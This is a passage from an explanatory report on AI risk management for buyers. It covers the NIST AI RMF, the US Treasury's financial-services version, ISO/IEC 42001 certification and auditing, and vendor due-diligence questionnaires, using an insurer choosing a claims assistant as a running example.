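- Check vendors and tools against databases of known incidents and vulnerabilities.
- Put a right to evaluate the vendor's processes into the contract, and ask for notice of serious incidents.
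- Rehearse the response to a failure of third-party AI.
- Reassess a bought model after fine-tuning, after connecting it to a new source of documents, or before a use that the first tests did not cover.

The last of these would apply if the vendor connected the assistant to the insurer's archive. Under the profile, the insurer would then have reason to assess the risks again, even if it saw the connection as a small convenience.

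The profile also suggests that companies define which generative AI built into other software, if any, is exempt from their inventory. Exempting a spelling tool could make sense, but a broad exemption would omit the AI features that vendors add to existing products, which many companies already struggle to find.

The coverage of NIST's Generative AI Profile is uneven because its working group concentrated on four subjects: governance, testing before launch, incident disclosure and content provenance (records of where content came from and who changed it). Four of the ten suggested actions under Govern 6.1 mention provenance. Those actions are useful to a newspaper buying an image generator, but an insurer would care more about whether its assistant interprets policies correctly. NIST says that not every action applies to every organisation, so the insurer should focus on those that address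 its own risks.

### Revisions and newer documents

The framework is due to change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The current version has a category on workforce diversity (Govern 3) and a subcategory on environmental impact (Measure 2.12), so a company that builds its forms around its numbering may have to redo them.

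In August 2026 NIST's website still described the revision as in progress, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after the framework. NIST's August pages contradict reports of a finished second version, such as AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning*. A buyer whose vendor promises to follow "AI RMF 2.0" should ask for a link to the document on NIST's site.

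NIST (2026) now uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" for its work on AI, which may also cause confusion. The term appears in a draft report of 9 November on attacks against AI systems, particularly agents. The draft sets out common terms for attacks and defences and is open for comment until 18 December. It could help the insurer's security staff and the vendor discuss an attack hidden in an uploaded invoice, but it doesn't replace the risk framework.

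NIST has also drafted a profile that applies its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. KPMG (2026), a large accounting and consulting firm, describes the profile as voluntary and preliminary, and says NIST intends it for use alongside the AI Risk Management Framework. KPMG thinks regulators may still use it to judge whether a company took enough care over security.

### The US Treasury's version for financial firms

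On 19 February 2026 the US Treasury released a version of the framework for financial services and a glossary of AI terms. According to *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm ZwillGen, neither document creates legal obligations. But the firm expects both to become a reference for examinations, internal audits, supplier oversight and contract negotiations. A US insurer could therefore encounter the framework in a contract or an audit without having chosen to use it.

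The Treasury's version keeps NIST's structure and adds 230 control objectives, about three for every NIST subcategory. Their subjects include third-party risk, validation, monitoring and consumer protection, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Many of the controls come with a responsible owner and evidence that should stand up to an audit, which goes further than NIST's one-sentence outcomes. For instance, an insurer could show that it has a contingency plan by producing the plan, the name of the person responsible and the notes from the last rehearsal.

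Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that a firm first answers a questionnaire about its stage of AI adoption. The controls are grouped by stage, so that firms can scale their risk management as they use more AI. This should help small firms, but the stage of adoption is a poor guide to the risk of a particular system. An insurer whose only AI is a chatbot that tells customers what their policy covers is at an early stage, yet a wrong answer can still cost a customer thousands of dollars. The insurer would benefit from setting its own risk tier for the chatbot and also reviewing the controls for later stages.

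More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework, and Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* notes that the Treasury's partnership with the industry calls it "industry-led". Their involvement probably made the controls more practical, but it also means that firms helped write the standard by which others may judge them. KPMG lists ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act, US guidance on banks' models and Singapore's guidelines among the documents it draws on. A firm that already follows one of these may therefore be able to reuse some of its evidence.

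### What companies mean when they say they use it

A company that says it uses the NIST framework could mean at least three things:

1. It cites the framework. The insurer's AI policy contains a sentence saying that the company follows NIST's principles. This takes an afternoon.
2. It matches existing controls to the framework. Someone makes a spreadsheet with the 72 subcategories in one column and the insurer's current policies, forms and committees in the next. This may take a few weeks. It can reveal gaps, such as a missing plan for supplier failure, but it doesn't test anything.
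3. It carries out the measurements. Staff test the claims assistant on real questions, record the errors and the uncertainty, compare the result with a limit set beforehand, and repeat the test when something changes. This takes continuing work on every important system.

Only the third gives the insurer new information about how the assistant behaves, but the second is still worthwhile and may be enough for a low-tier use.

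Published adoption figures do not separate the three uses, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how many companies use the framework in any demanding sense. Optro, which sells governance software, reports that 49% of the organisations it surveyed are "aligning with" the framework. A company could choose that answer after doing any of the three, or while planning to do the first. AI Era's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* gives a higher figure, 78% of large enterprises implementing AI, but does not provide a survey or sample to support it. Even if accurate, the 78% refers to companies that cite the framework.

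*GRC Teams Scale AI Governance*, a survey by Hyperproof, covers both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Hyperproof concludes from the responses that many organisations are putting AI risk management into practice rather than only talking about it. That may be true, but naming a framework in a survey is weak evidence for it. Hyperproof also sells software for managing compliance with frameworks, so it benefits if adoption looks widespread.

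Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) covers 525 professionals in the US and reports that 74% of enterprises say they are ready for an AI audit but "only 27% actually are". Schellman did not audit the enterprises. The 27% is the share who reported a fully mature governance programme, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI*. Both figures are respondents' opinions of their own organisations, and a company could pass an audit with a programme that it considers less than fully mature. Schellman also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a gap. Neither figure shows how many companies use NIST's framework or the ISO standard.

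A better survey would ask for information that a company can have only if it did the work, such as "For how many of your high-risk AI systems did you record an error rate in the past 12 months, and how many did you change or stop as a result?" The insurer can ask a similar question of a vendor that advertises its alignment with NIST.

### A framework without a pass mark

A company could adopt the framework in its documents without following it in practice. NIST sets no maximum error rate or acceptable level of risk. It states that the Playbook is not a checklist, and companies may use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like. *Working Checklists for the NIST AI RMF* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Airia, reports that companies typically write down their Govern policies and consider the function finished, while a risk committee holds meetings that produce minutes but no decisions.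 This is the opinion of a vendor that sells a remedy, but it is consistent with EY's finding that nearly half of AI decision-makers knew their company had bypassed its governance process.

NIST wrote in 2023 that using its AI Risk Management Framework alone would not create the accountability or incentives that risk management needs, and that senior managers have to be committed to managing risk.

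A single pass mark would arguably make little sense for such different uses. A 1% error rate may be fine for a tool that drafts marketing emails but unacceptable for one that summarises patients' allergies. NIST therefore leaves the limits to laws, industry rules and the organisations themselves, and the Treasury's version shows how an industry can add detail. The shared vocabulary also has some value. If the insurer, the vendor and an auditor all understand Manage 2.4 as the ability to switch a system off, they can argue about whether the assistant has a working switch instead of what to call it.

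Both sides have a point, but the objection is strongest against companies that cite the framework's name as proof of safety. A company can still set its own pass mark under a flexible framework, but the mark is only meaningful if the company sets it before testing. An insurer that waits for its test results before deciding how many wrong refusals it can tolerate can pass almost any result. It can avoid this by writing down beforehand that it will take the assistant offline if there are more than five a month. NIST does include one firm instruction of this kind, that an organisation should safely stop developing or deploying a system with unacceptable risks until it can manage them.

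In 2023, NIST left open whether the framework reduces harm. It said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work, and encouraged organisations to check whether the framework had improved their own risk management. None of the adoption figures above compares incidents at companies that use the framework with incidents at companies that don't. The survey by EY and Oxford Economics doesn't either, because it grouped organisations by their controls on agents rather than by the framework they followed.

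It would be difficult to compare companies that follow the framework closely with those that don't fairly. Companies that follow it closely should look harder for errors, so they may report more incidents. Company size would also affect the comparison, because larger companies probably use more AI and have more staff to complete the paperwork. Counting only incidents that became public would avoid some of these problems, but most wrong refusals are never publicly reported.

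The insurer can test for itself whether a single control works. It could have someone check a random sample of the assistant's answers every month, using the same method before and after it introduces the control. If wrong refusals fall by four-fifths, the control is probably working, whatever subcategory it belongs to.

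## ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate tells a buyer

Any company can say it follows the NIST framework, and no outsider has to check. With ISO/IEC 42001, a company can hire an independent auditor to compare its practice with the standard and, if it passes, get a certificate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published the standard jointly with the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The standard is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so both the insurer and its vendor could seek a certificate.

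ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It sets requirements for how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects mistakes. ISO has similar standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). An auditor who certifies the claims assistant's vendor has seen evidence that the vendor has a procedure for finding wrong answers and deciding what to do about them, but the assistant may still give a lot of wrong answers.

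### Scope, risks and effects on people

A company first decides which of its activities the management system covers. It can choose one part of its business, and ISO then treats that part as the whole organisation and the people who run it as top management. A software company with ten products could therefore certify the team behind one of them and still advertise the certificate under the company's name.

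Within that scope, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies risks, assesses their consequences for itself, individuals and society, estimates how likely they are, and compares the results with its criteria. Its managers must approve the plan for dealing with the risks and the decision to accept any risk that remains.

If the vendor's criteria allow one wrong answer in 50, the system could give 1,000 wrong answers to the insurer's 50,000 messages a month, twice as many as the insurer expected. The vendor could follow the standard and still sell a system that the insurer would consider too risky.

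The standard also requires an AI system impact assessment, which covers how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and society. For the claims assistant, this would include the harm to customers who give up valid claims after a wrong refusal. A foreseeable misuse might be a claims handler asking the chatbot what a policy covers instead of reading the policy.

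AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 42005 among the new standards of 2025. The standard gives guidance on carrying out these assessments over a system's life. Companies can't get a certificate for following it, but it may still affect certification because auditors of AI management systems are supposed to know it.

### The statement of applicability and the 38 controls

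Annex A of the standard lists controls that a company can use to reduce its risks. RiskProfs, which publishes a guide to the annex, counts 38 controls under nine objectives, from company policies (A.2) to suppliers and customers (A.10). A company doesn't have to use all 38. It decides which controls it needs for its risks, checks Annex A for anything it has missed, and adds controls of its own if necessary.

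The company records the result in a statement of applicability, with a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. The insurer could reasonably leave out the control on responsible design and development, because it buys its AI. If the vendor left out the same control for an assistant it builds, the insurer should ask why. The certificate would not show the omission, so the insurer should also ask for the statement. Under the standard, a company should make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". This wording supports a customer's request but does not clearly entitle the customer to an answer.

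Three of the controls deal with other companies:

- A.10.2, allocating responsibilities: the company divides responsibilities for the AI system between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties, according to Aviso Consultancy.
- A.10.3, suppliers: the company makes sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI.
- A.10.4, customers: the company takes its customers into account in that approach.

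*ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.10 Explained* (Edwards, 2024) describes the A.10 controls as meant to keep accountability clear when third parties are involved. But a clear division of responsibilities can still be bad for the customer. The vendor could meet A.10.2 with a document that makes the insurer responsible for checking every answer, which would be useful to know before signing. NIST matches the guidance on A.10.2 and A.10.3 to Govern 6.1, its subcategory on third-party risks, so the insurer could use the same records for both frameworks.

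### From choosing a scope to renewal

KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026) describes the process from the point of view of a firm that issues certificates. For the insurer's vendor, it would go roughly like this:

1. Scope. The vendor chooses the products, offices and teams to include.
2. Preparation. It assesses the risks and impacts, writes the statement of applicability, puts the controls into use and audits itself.
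3. Stage 1 audit. The auditor reads the documents and points out gaps.
4. Stage 2 audit. The auditor interviews staff, checks controls in the technical systems, and looks at monitoring records and the vendor's internal audits.
5. Corrections. The vendor fixes the problems and provides evidence that it has done so.
6. Certificate. The certifier issues a certificate that is valid for three years.
7. Surveillance. The auditor returns each year to check selected controls and whether the vendor is still reassessing its risks.
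8. Renewal. A new certification audit takes place in the third year.

If the vendor got its certificate in June 2026, it would have surveillance audits in 2027 and 2028 and need to renew by June 2029. It could switch the assistant to a different model several times between audits. The standard would require it to manage those changes, but the auditor might review only some of them, months later.

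KPMG says the cost of certification depends on the company's size, the number of sites and AI uses, and how much of the management system it already has. A vendor already certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can reuse some of its existing system because ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure.

### Rules for the auditors

ISO writes the standards but leaves certification to private firms. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets extra rules for firms that certify AI management systems. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must understand the kind of AI and the industry it audits. An audit of the claims assistant's vendor would therefore need people who know about language models and insurance.

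Few auditors have much experience with this standard, so until the end of 2027 the rules let a lead auditor count three information security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. This is probably unavoidable for a new standard, but the insurer could ask who led the vendor's audit.

Certifiers may not advise their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out those clients' internal audits. They can check whether a client is ready for an audit but can't recommend specific solutions. Before the audit, they must ask whether the client will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data, and decide whether they can do an adequate audit without it, so a company can get a certificate even if its auditors never saw its code.

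The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a vendor that puts an "ISO 42001 certified" badge on the claims assistant itself overstates what its certificate covers.

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the US, check the certifiers. Accreditation is voluntary, and IAF (2024), an international association of accreditation bodies, warns that certificates from unaccredited certifiers look like any others. The insurer should look for an accreditation mark and confirm it with the accreditation body.

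A buyer also has reason to check a certificate that was issued quickly. SIS Certifications' *ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence* advertises certification "in 30 Days", with an asterisk. This might be possible for a company that has run a suitable system for some time, but a company that starts from nothing would have very little practice for the auditor to inspect after 30 days.

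### How many certificates exist

The published estimates of how many organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001 are all in the hundreds. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, put the number below 500 in early 2026. *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), by the training company NovelVista, gives about 350 for mid-2026, based on industry compilations that it doesn't name. In an October press release, carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026), the Malaysian technology company Aventra said it was one of fewer than 400 certificate holders.

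The later figures probably come from old or incomplete lists, since the total is unlikely to have stayed flat or fallen while companies kept announcing new certificates. Compilers can easily miss a company that doesn't publicise its certificate. Aventra and ISMS.online also have a reason to prefer a low number, because both present the certificate as a rare advantage. It seems safe to say that several hundred organisations held a certificate in 2026, but the true number could be well above 500.

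ISO's yearly survey of certifiers should eventually give a better count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but the standard isn't among the 16 covered in GlobalSTD's (2025) summary of the 2024 edition. The same survey found 96,709 valid certificates for information security, about 275 times NovelVista's estimate for AI certificates.

Accurate counts of certificates can differ because surveys count different things. An insurer with one certificate covering 12 offices could be counted as one organisation, one certificate or 12 sites. Mesopartner found that some certifiers had reported certificates when ISO asked for sites, and that important certifiers in the UK, the US and Japan were missing from ISO's 2019 results. IAF CertSearch's *Market Intelligence* draws on an online database of certificates from accredited certifiers, while ISO's survey includes certifiers that may not be in that database.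 A buyer who can't find a vendor's certificate in the database therefore has reason to ask the vendor for an explanation, but the certificate may still be valid.

### Who holds them

Most of the well-known certificate holders sell AI. CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)* (Menhinick and Faini, 2026) reports that Oracle became certified in March 2026.

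Smaller sellers have certificates too, including 1Stream, a South African company that sells AI voice agents, and WPH Digital, a Singapore consultancy certified by BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company. BSI also certified the US software company Loyalty Juggernaut. Thailand Business News' *Loyalty Juggernaut Advances Responsible AI with ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) reports that the certificate covers the management of the AI agents in one product, GRAVTY. A customer that bought something else from the company would need to check whether the certificate applies.

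Ordinary deployers with a certificate are harder to find. The financial services group IQ-EQ (2025) announced one in December 2025. So (2026) reports in *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* that the law firm Clayton Utz got one in June 2026. Changi Airport in Singapore also has one. These examples come mostly from announcements, so they overrepresent companies that want publicity. But it makes sense for IQ-EQ and Clayton Utz to get certified, because their business clients may ask how they handle confidential data, while few shoppers consider AI certificates when choosing a supermarket.

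Few companies are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, so when large shares of companies say in surveys that they follow it, most of them do not mean that they are certified.

### Reading the AWS certificate

Suppose the vendor runs the claims assistant on a model it rents through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. The vendor sends the insurer AWS's certificate as evidence that the assistant is safe.

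AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, the workplace assistant Amazon Q Business, Textract (which reads documents) and Transcribe (which turns speech into text). In November 2025 AWS passed its first surveillance audit with no findings, meaning the auditors reported no failures to meet the standard in what they examined. The original certification audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so its auditors could not have followed that standard's published rules on auditors' AI experience.

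Here is how far the certificate gets the insurer:

| The insurer's question | What the certificate tells it |
|---|---|
| Has an outsider examined how AWS manages AI risks in Bedrock? | Yes, in the original audit and again a year later |
| Does that include the claims assistant? | No. The vendor's instructions, filter and document search belong to the vendor |
| Did the model's developer manage the training well? | No, unless AWS trained the model. Otherwise the insurer needs evidence from the developer |
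| How often does the assistant wrongly refuse cover? | Nothing |
| Will the insurer hear before the model changes? | Nothing definite. AWS's customer is the vendor, so this depends on two contracts |
| Who pays if a customer loses money? | Nothing |

The insurer would find the sites on the certificate, which must list them under the general rules for certification. These are the places where AWS runs the management system, and they may not include the data centre that processes the insurer's messages. If the insurer needs those messages to stay in one country, it should get that promise in the contract. It should also check the current list of services, since AWS may have added some after 2024.

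The AWS certificate is still useful because without it the insurer would have to rely on AWS's own account of how it manages Bedrock, and a company with one chatbot has little chance of auditing Amazon. But the most important missing document is a certificate for the vendor with a scope that includes the claims assistant, though even with that, the insurer wouldn't know the assistant's error rate.

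### How much weight to give a certificate

The practical argument for certification is that it saves repeated work. Suppose a vendor has 300 business clients, and each sends it 40 similar questions about AI policies, responsibilities and internal audits. If each answer takes five minutes, the vendor spends 1,000 hours answering. One audit could replace most of those answers with better evidence, because an auditor can interview staff and look at records, while a client with a questionnaire usually sees only what the vendor writes. The auditor's yearly visits also make it harder for a company to write a policy and forget about it.

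According to CEPA, the certificate confirms a process for identifying and managing risks, but it does not guarantee that ChatGPT answers correctly or that nobody can misuse Claude. Sellers claim more than this, and their descriptions are less accurate. Aventra says its certificate lets clients "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months. In *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI*, von Maltitz (2026), 1Stream's chief executive, writes that the standard ensures companies can demonstrate that their AI operates responsibly.

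Critics often object that the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. The ban on consulting removes one conflict of interest, but the certifier still wants to be rehired for the next three-year cycle. Accreditation helps because careless certifiers risk losing it. Financial audits have the same weakness, and investors still find them useful. The remaining conflict is a good reason to reject unaccredited certificates, but a weak reason to ignore accredited ones.

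A more common problem for buyers is a certificate whose scope is too narrow to cover the product they are buying. CEPA notes that even AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified only parts of their AI operations. The insurer can check for this in a few minutes by comparing the certificate's scope with the product.

The standard sets no performance requirement, which matters most for a high-tier use. Two certified vendors could sell assistants with very different error rates, and the insurer could not use the certificates to choose between them. There is also little basis yet for saying that certified companies cause fewer AI incidents, because the standard is only three years old and few companies are certified.

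A certificate also does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. ISMS.online calls ISO/IEC 42001 the leading candidate for a standard that providers could use to show they meet the Act. In July 2026, however, European standards bodies published a separate standard for the quality controls of high-risk AI providers. CEPA says that companies following the new standard will be presumed to comply once the European Commission recognises it, and that the two standards are not interchangeable. The same bodies had adopted the ISO (2023) text unchanged as a European standard in March, so a vendor can truthfully say that it meets a European AI standard without having shown that it complies with the Act.

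For both the meeting-notes tool and the claims assistant, an accredited certificate with the right scope could reasonably replace most of the insurer's questions about how the vendor manages AI, but the insurer would still have to test the claims assistant's answers. Requiring every vendor to have a certificate would be a mistake for now because it would exclude most of the market. That includes small vendors, which CEPA warns may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors, and one of them might have the assistant that makes the fewest mistakes.

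## Checking a vendor before buying

Suppose the insurer is still choosing between five vendors for its claims assistant. Before signing, it checks the vendors and their products, a process called due diligence, and it should repeat the checks whenever the contract comes up for renewal. A certificate may answer some questions about how a vendor manages AI, but the insurer still has to find out which model the assistant uses, where customers' messages go and how the vendor deals with faults.

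### From screening to approval

For a high-tier use like this one, the checks might go as follows:

1. Screening. The insurer asks all five vendors a few questions that could rule them out. Will they name the underlying model, let the insurer test the product, and give notice before the model changes? Two refuse and drop out.
2. Questionnaire. The other three fill in a longer form about security, data, testing and suppliers.
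3. Documents. The insurer requests evidence for the most important answers, such as a recent security audit, test results for the assistant, a list of subcontractors and copies of past notices about model changes.
4. Follow-up. Staff compare the answers with the documents and call the vendors about anything that doesn't fit. One vendor wrote that it deletes messages after 30 days, but its subcontractors include a logging company that keeps them for a year.
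5. Scoring. Security, privacy, legal and risk staff each rate the answers in their own area.
6. Decision. The insurer picks the vendor with the logging problem, on condition that it fixes the problem before any customer uses the assistant.

The insurer keeps a vendor file with the dated answers, documents, call notes, scores, reasons for the decision, and a deadline for each condition. The *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), written for financial firms by FS-ISAC, their organisation for sharing cyber threat information, also ends with a final report and archiving. The file matters most a year or two later, when the vendor announces a new model and the person who did the original checks has left.

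State of AI, a consultant's website, recommends three other screening questions: whether the vendor can document where the training data came from, whether it has a process for announcing model updates, and whether it can provide independent results on bias. The question about updates is good. The question about training data could rule out most vendors that build on another company's closed model, including the one with the best product, because the model provider may not have told them where the data came from.

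*The AI security questionnaire, sentence-by-sentence for 2026* (Braidwood, 2026) scores each answer from 0 to 4. A 4 means comprehensive controls backed by documents, tests and an audit, and a 0 means no controls or evidence and leads to rejection. Braidwood, who runs a company that sells this kind of evidence, gives model security 20% of the total, data governance, supply chain, fairness and compliance 15% each, and transparency and operations 10% each.

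An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose vendor A scores 0 for model security and 4 for everything else, while vendor B scores 3 throughout:

- Vendor A: 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 4 = 3.2
- Vendor B: 3.0

Vendor A wins, although its assistant may follow any instruction hidden in a repair invoice. The insurer can prevent this by rejecting any vendor that scores a zero, whatever its average. It could also rate the controls and the evidence separately. Braidwood's scale combines them, so a vendor with a good filter and poor paperwork could get the same 2 as one with the reverse.

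### The standard questionnaires

Several organisations publish questionnaires that cover AI, so the insurer does not have to write all its own questions. A vendor that has completed one can send the same answers to many customers, which could save a lot of work. State of AI reports that a vendor needs 20 to 40 hours to complete a questionnaire by hand, but that estimate comes from companies that sell help with completing them.

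The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ). Vendors can use it to assess themselves, and buyers to assess vendors, according to its *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025). The questions correspond to controls in the AI Controls Matrix (AICM). Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 320 questions and 247 control objectives in 18 areas.

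The matrix distinguishes between the companies in the supply chain, including model providers, cloud companies, application providers and customers. This helps with questions that the vendor cannot answer alone. For example, the model security area has 13 controls on subjects such as protecting a model's weights from theft or tampering. If the assistant runs on another company's closed model, the vendor has no weights to protect, so a useful answer would name the model provider and attach whatever evidence the provider gives its customers.

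Each part of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) includes a control, a question about it, and the stage of the system's life to which it applies. One example question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A vendor can truthfully answer yes even if its audits are useless. But the form also has a section for justifying the answers and providing evidence, and the insurer should read that section before the yes-or-no answers.

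Many buyers in finance, in healthcare and at large companies use the Standardized Information Gathering (SIG) questionnaire, which comes in three lengths. Universities have their own questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT).

| Questionnaire | Main users | Number of questions | What it covers on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ 1.1 | Technology companies and their customers | 320 | Everything |
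| SIG 2026 | Finance, healthcare, large companies | 128, 627 or 1,936 | A section on AI governance, from data collection to monitoring |
| HECVAT 4 | Universities | 321 | 32 questions, including protection of training data, checks on outputs, and bias |
| FS-ISAC workbook | Financial firms | Not a fixed survey form; comes with an assessment method | Risks of generative AI |

More questions are not necessarily better. If the insurer's staff spend two minutes on each answer, they need about an hour for the 32 AI questions in HECVAT, 11 hours for the AI-CAIQ and 65 hours for the longest SIG, for each of the three remaining vendors. The insurer allows only 40 hours for a whole high-tier review, so the longest SIG would take far too long.

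RiskTemplate (2026) suggests adding 20 questions about AI to the checks a company already makes, because most teams are too small to run a separate process. That approach makes sense for the meeting-notes tool. For the claims assistant, the insurer could take the security questions from a standard form and write its own questions about insurance policies and customers.

The insurer should also check the date and version of any completed form. Version 1.1 of the AI-CAIQ came out in June 2026, so a completed October 2025 version lacks the latest additions and may predate a change to the vendor's model. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme has two levels. The first is a self-assessment and the second involves an outside audit, so if a vendor mentions STAR, the insurer should ask which level it means.

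### Answers that the insurer can check

A checkable answer includes a fact that could turn out to be wrong, such as a date, a version or a test result. Here are some typical questions with invented answers:

| Question | Answer of little use | Checkable answer | How the insurer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does the assistant use? | "A leading language model" | The provider, the model's name and version, and the date of the last change | Look at the settings during a live demonstration |
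| How do you stop hidden instructions in uploaded files? | "Industry-standard protection" | A dated report in which 6 of 200 attacks succeeded, with the fixes | Upload some doctored invoices |
| How long do you keep messages? | "As long as the law requires" | 30 days, or 60 for backups, with a list of every company that holds a copy | Compare the contract and the subcontractors' terms |
| What happens when the model changes? | "We continuously improve the product" | Customers get 30 days' notice and can use the old version during that time | Ask for the last three notices |
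| Have you tested for unfair results? | A web page about responsible AI | A report that gives the groups, the measure and the number of cases | See whether it covers people writing in a second language |

The report with six successful attacks is better evidence than a claim that no attack has ever worked, because it shows that someone tried to attack the system and gives the insurer's security staff attacks they can repeat. A vendor can also give a good answer by admitting what it does not know. "The model provider does not tell us what data it used, and here is its public summary" is more useful than a confident statement about data the vendor has never seen.

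Braidwood warns buyers about vendors who say they use a major provider and therefore inherit its security. The provider may protect its own computers well, but it didn't write the vendor's instructions to the model or decide which files the assistant can search. If those instructions let one customer see another customer's claim, the provider's security audit won't help.

According to State of AI, most vendors cannot fully document their training data, and many struggle with questions about hidden instructions, model updates and bias. This is plausible, but the site gives no count of vendors to support it. The site also cites Braidwood's company for the claim that 87% of organisations escalate when a vendor claims inherited security. Braidwood, crediting another firm's study, gives 87% as the share that escalate when a vendor doesn't respond, so the figure doesn't measure how buyers react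 to a claim of inherited security.

### What the insurer has to take on trust

The insurer can verify three kinds of information reasonably well before it signs.

A company can read the data terms to learn what the vendor and model provider have promised, including whether either may train on customers' messages. It could run a limited test of whether they keep those promises by putting an invented customer into a test account, asking the vendor to delete the record, and checking whether the assistant still finds it. The test wouldn't show whether a copy remains in a backup.

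The insurer can read the vendor's security reports. Many software companies have a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their controls. The insurer should check that the report includes the claims assistant and covers a recent period. A report on the vendor's older claims software may not cover the AI the vendor has since added.

The insurer can also test the product on its own policies and past questions. This provides evidence that no questionnaire can supply, because only the insurer has those questions and the correct answers.

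The training data is much harder to check. The insurer can ask whether it included personal data or copyrighted books, but only the model provider knows, and the vendor can at best pass on the provider's reply. The insurer also has to rely on the provider for the results of its internal tests. When large providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic release a new model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, known weaknesses and safety tests. The insurer can use the card to choose what to test. If it describes attacks through uploaded documents, for example, the insurer has reason to test the invoices more thoroughly. But the provider chose which tests to report, and it tested the model without the vendor's filter and instructions. The card may also describe a newer model than the one in the product.

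Providers differ a lot in how much they publish, as the scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index show. The documents they do publish are hard to compare. Braidwood cites an analysis that found 947 different section names in the documentation for five leading models and 100 models on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different labels. An employee who searches each document for "intended use" could easily miss a warning under another heading.

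Subcontractors are a further problem, and the most important one is often the model provider. Risk departments call the vendor a third party and the vendor's own suppliers fourth parties. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,465 people who work on supplier checks, 58% said their organisation does not assess fourth parties at all, and 23% said it does so consistently. The survey covers suppliers of every kind, but if these organisations check AI vendors in the same way, more than half of them do not assess the company that trained the vendor's model when that company is a separate supplier.

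### How well UK financial firms understand the AI they buy

The best recent evidence on how companies check AI vendors before buying comes from a survey by the UK's financial supervisors, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It is the fourth in a series, and the Bank of England published it on 26 October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies took part. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey.

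Bought AI makes up a minority of the systems these firms use, but a majority of the most important ones:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party share of all reported AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of systems that firms rated highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |

Highly material systems are those that matter a great deal to the firm. In 2024, third parties supplied about the same share of these systems as of AI in general. By 2026, their share was 14 percentage points higher among highly material systems than among AI in general, so firms were using bought AI for important tasks too.

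The rise from 35% to 53% is less certain than the 2026 figure. The regulators cautioned that differences in the respondents and the scope of the survey limit direct comparisons with earlier years. If a few large banks with hundreds of systems answered in only one of the years, the shares could change even if no firm changed its practices. The unit counted may also affect the comparison. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) counted use cases, while DIGIT describes the 2026 figures as shares of systems, so a chatbot with three purposes could count as three use cases but only one system.

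Only 24% of these firms reported deep knowledge of the systems they had bought, and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings. The figures add up to more than 100%, so if both describe the same group of firms, some gave both answers. A bank, for example, may understand a fraud detector thoroughly and still depend on the vendor's word about how it stores data.

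The sample is small and was not random. If about 100 firms answered, even a random sample of that size would give each figure a margin of error of around eight points. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part. Those firms rated their own knowledge and have little reason to understate it to their regulators, so the true share with deep knowledge is more likely to be below 24% than above it.

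Companies sometimes buy AI systems without knowing them well. DIGIT reports that 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI, while 40% named information security and operational resilience. If the same firms answered the questions about transparency and knowledge, at least 42% lacked deep knowledge of the systems they bought but did not consider limited transparency a major constraint.

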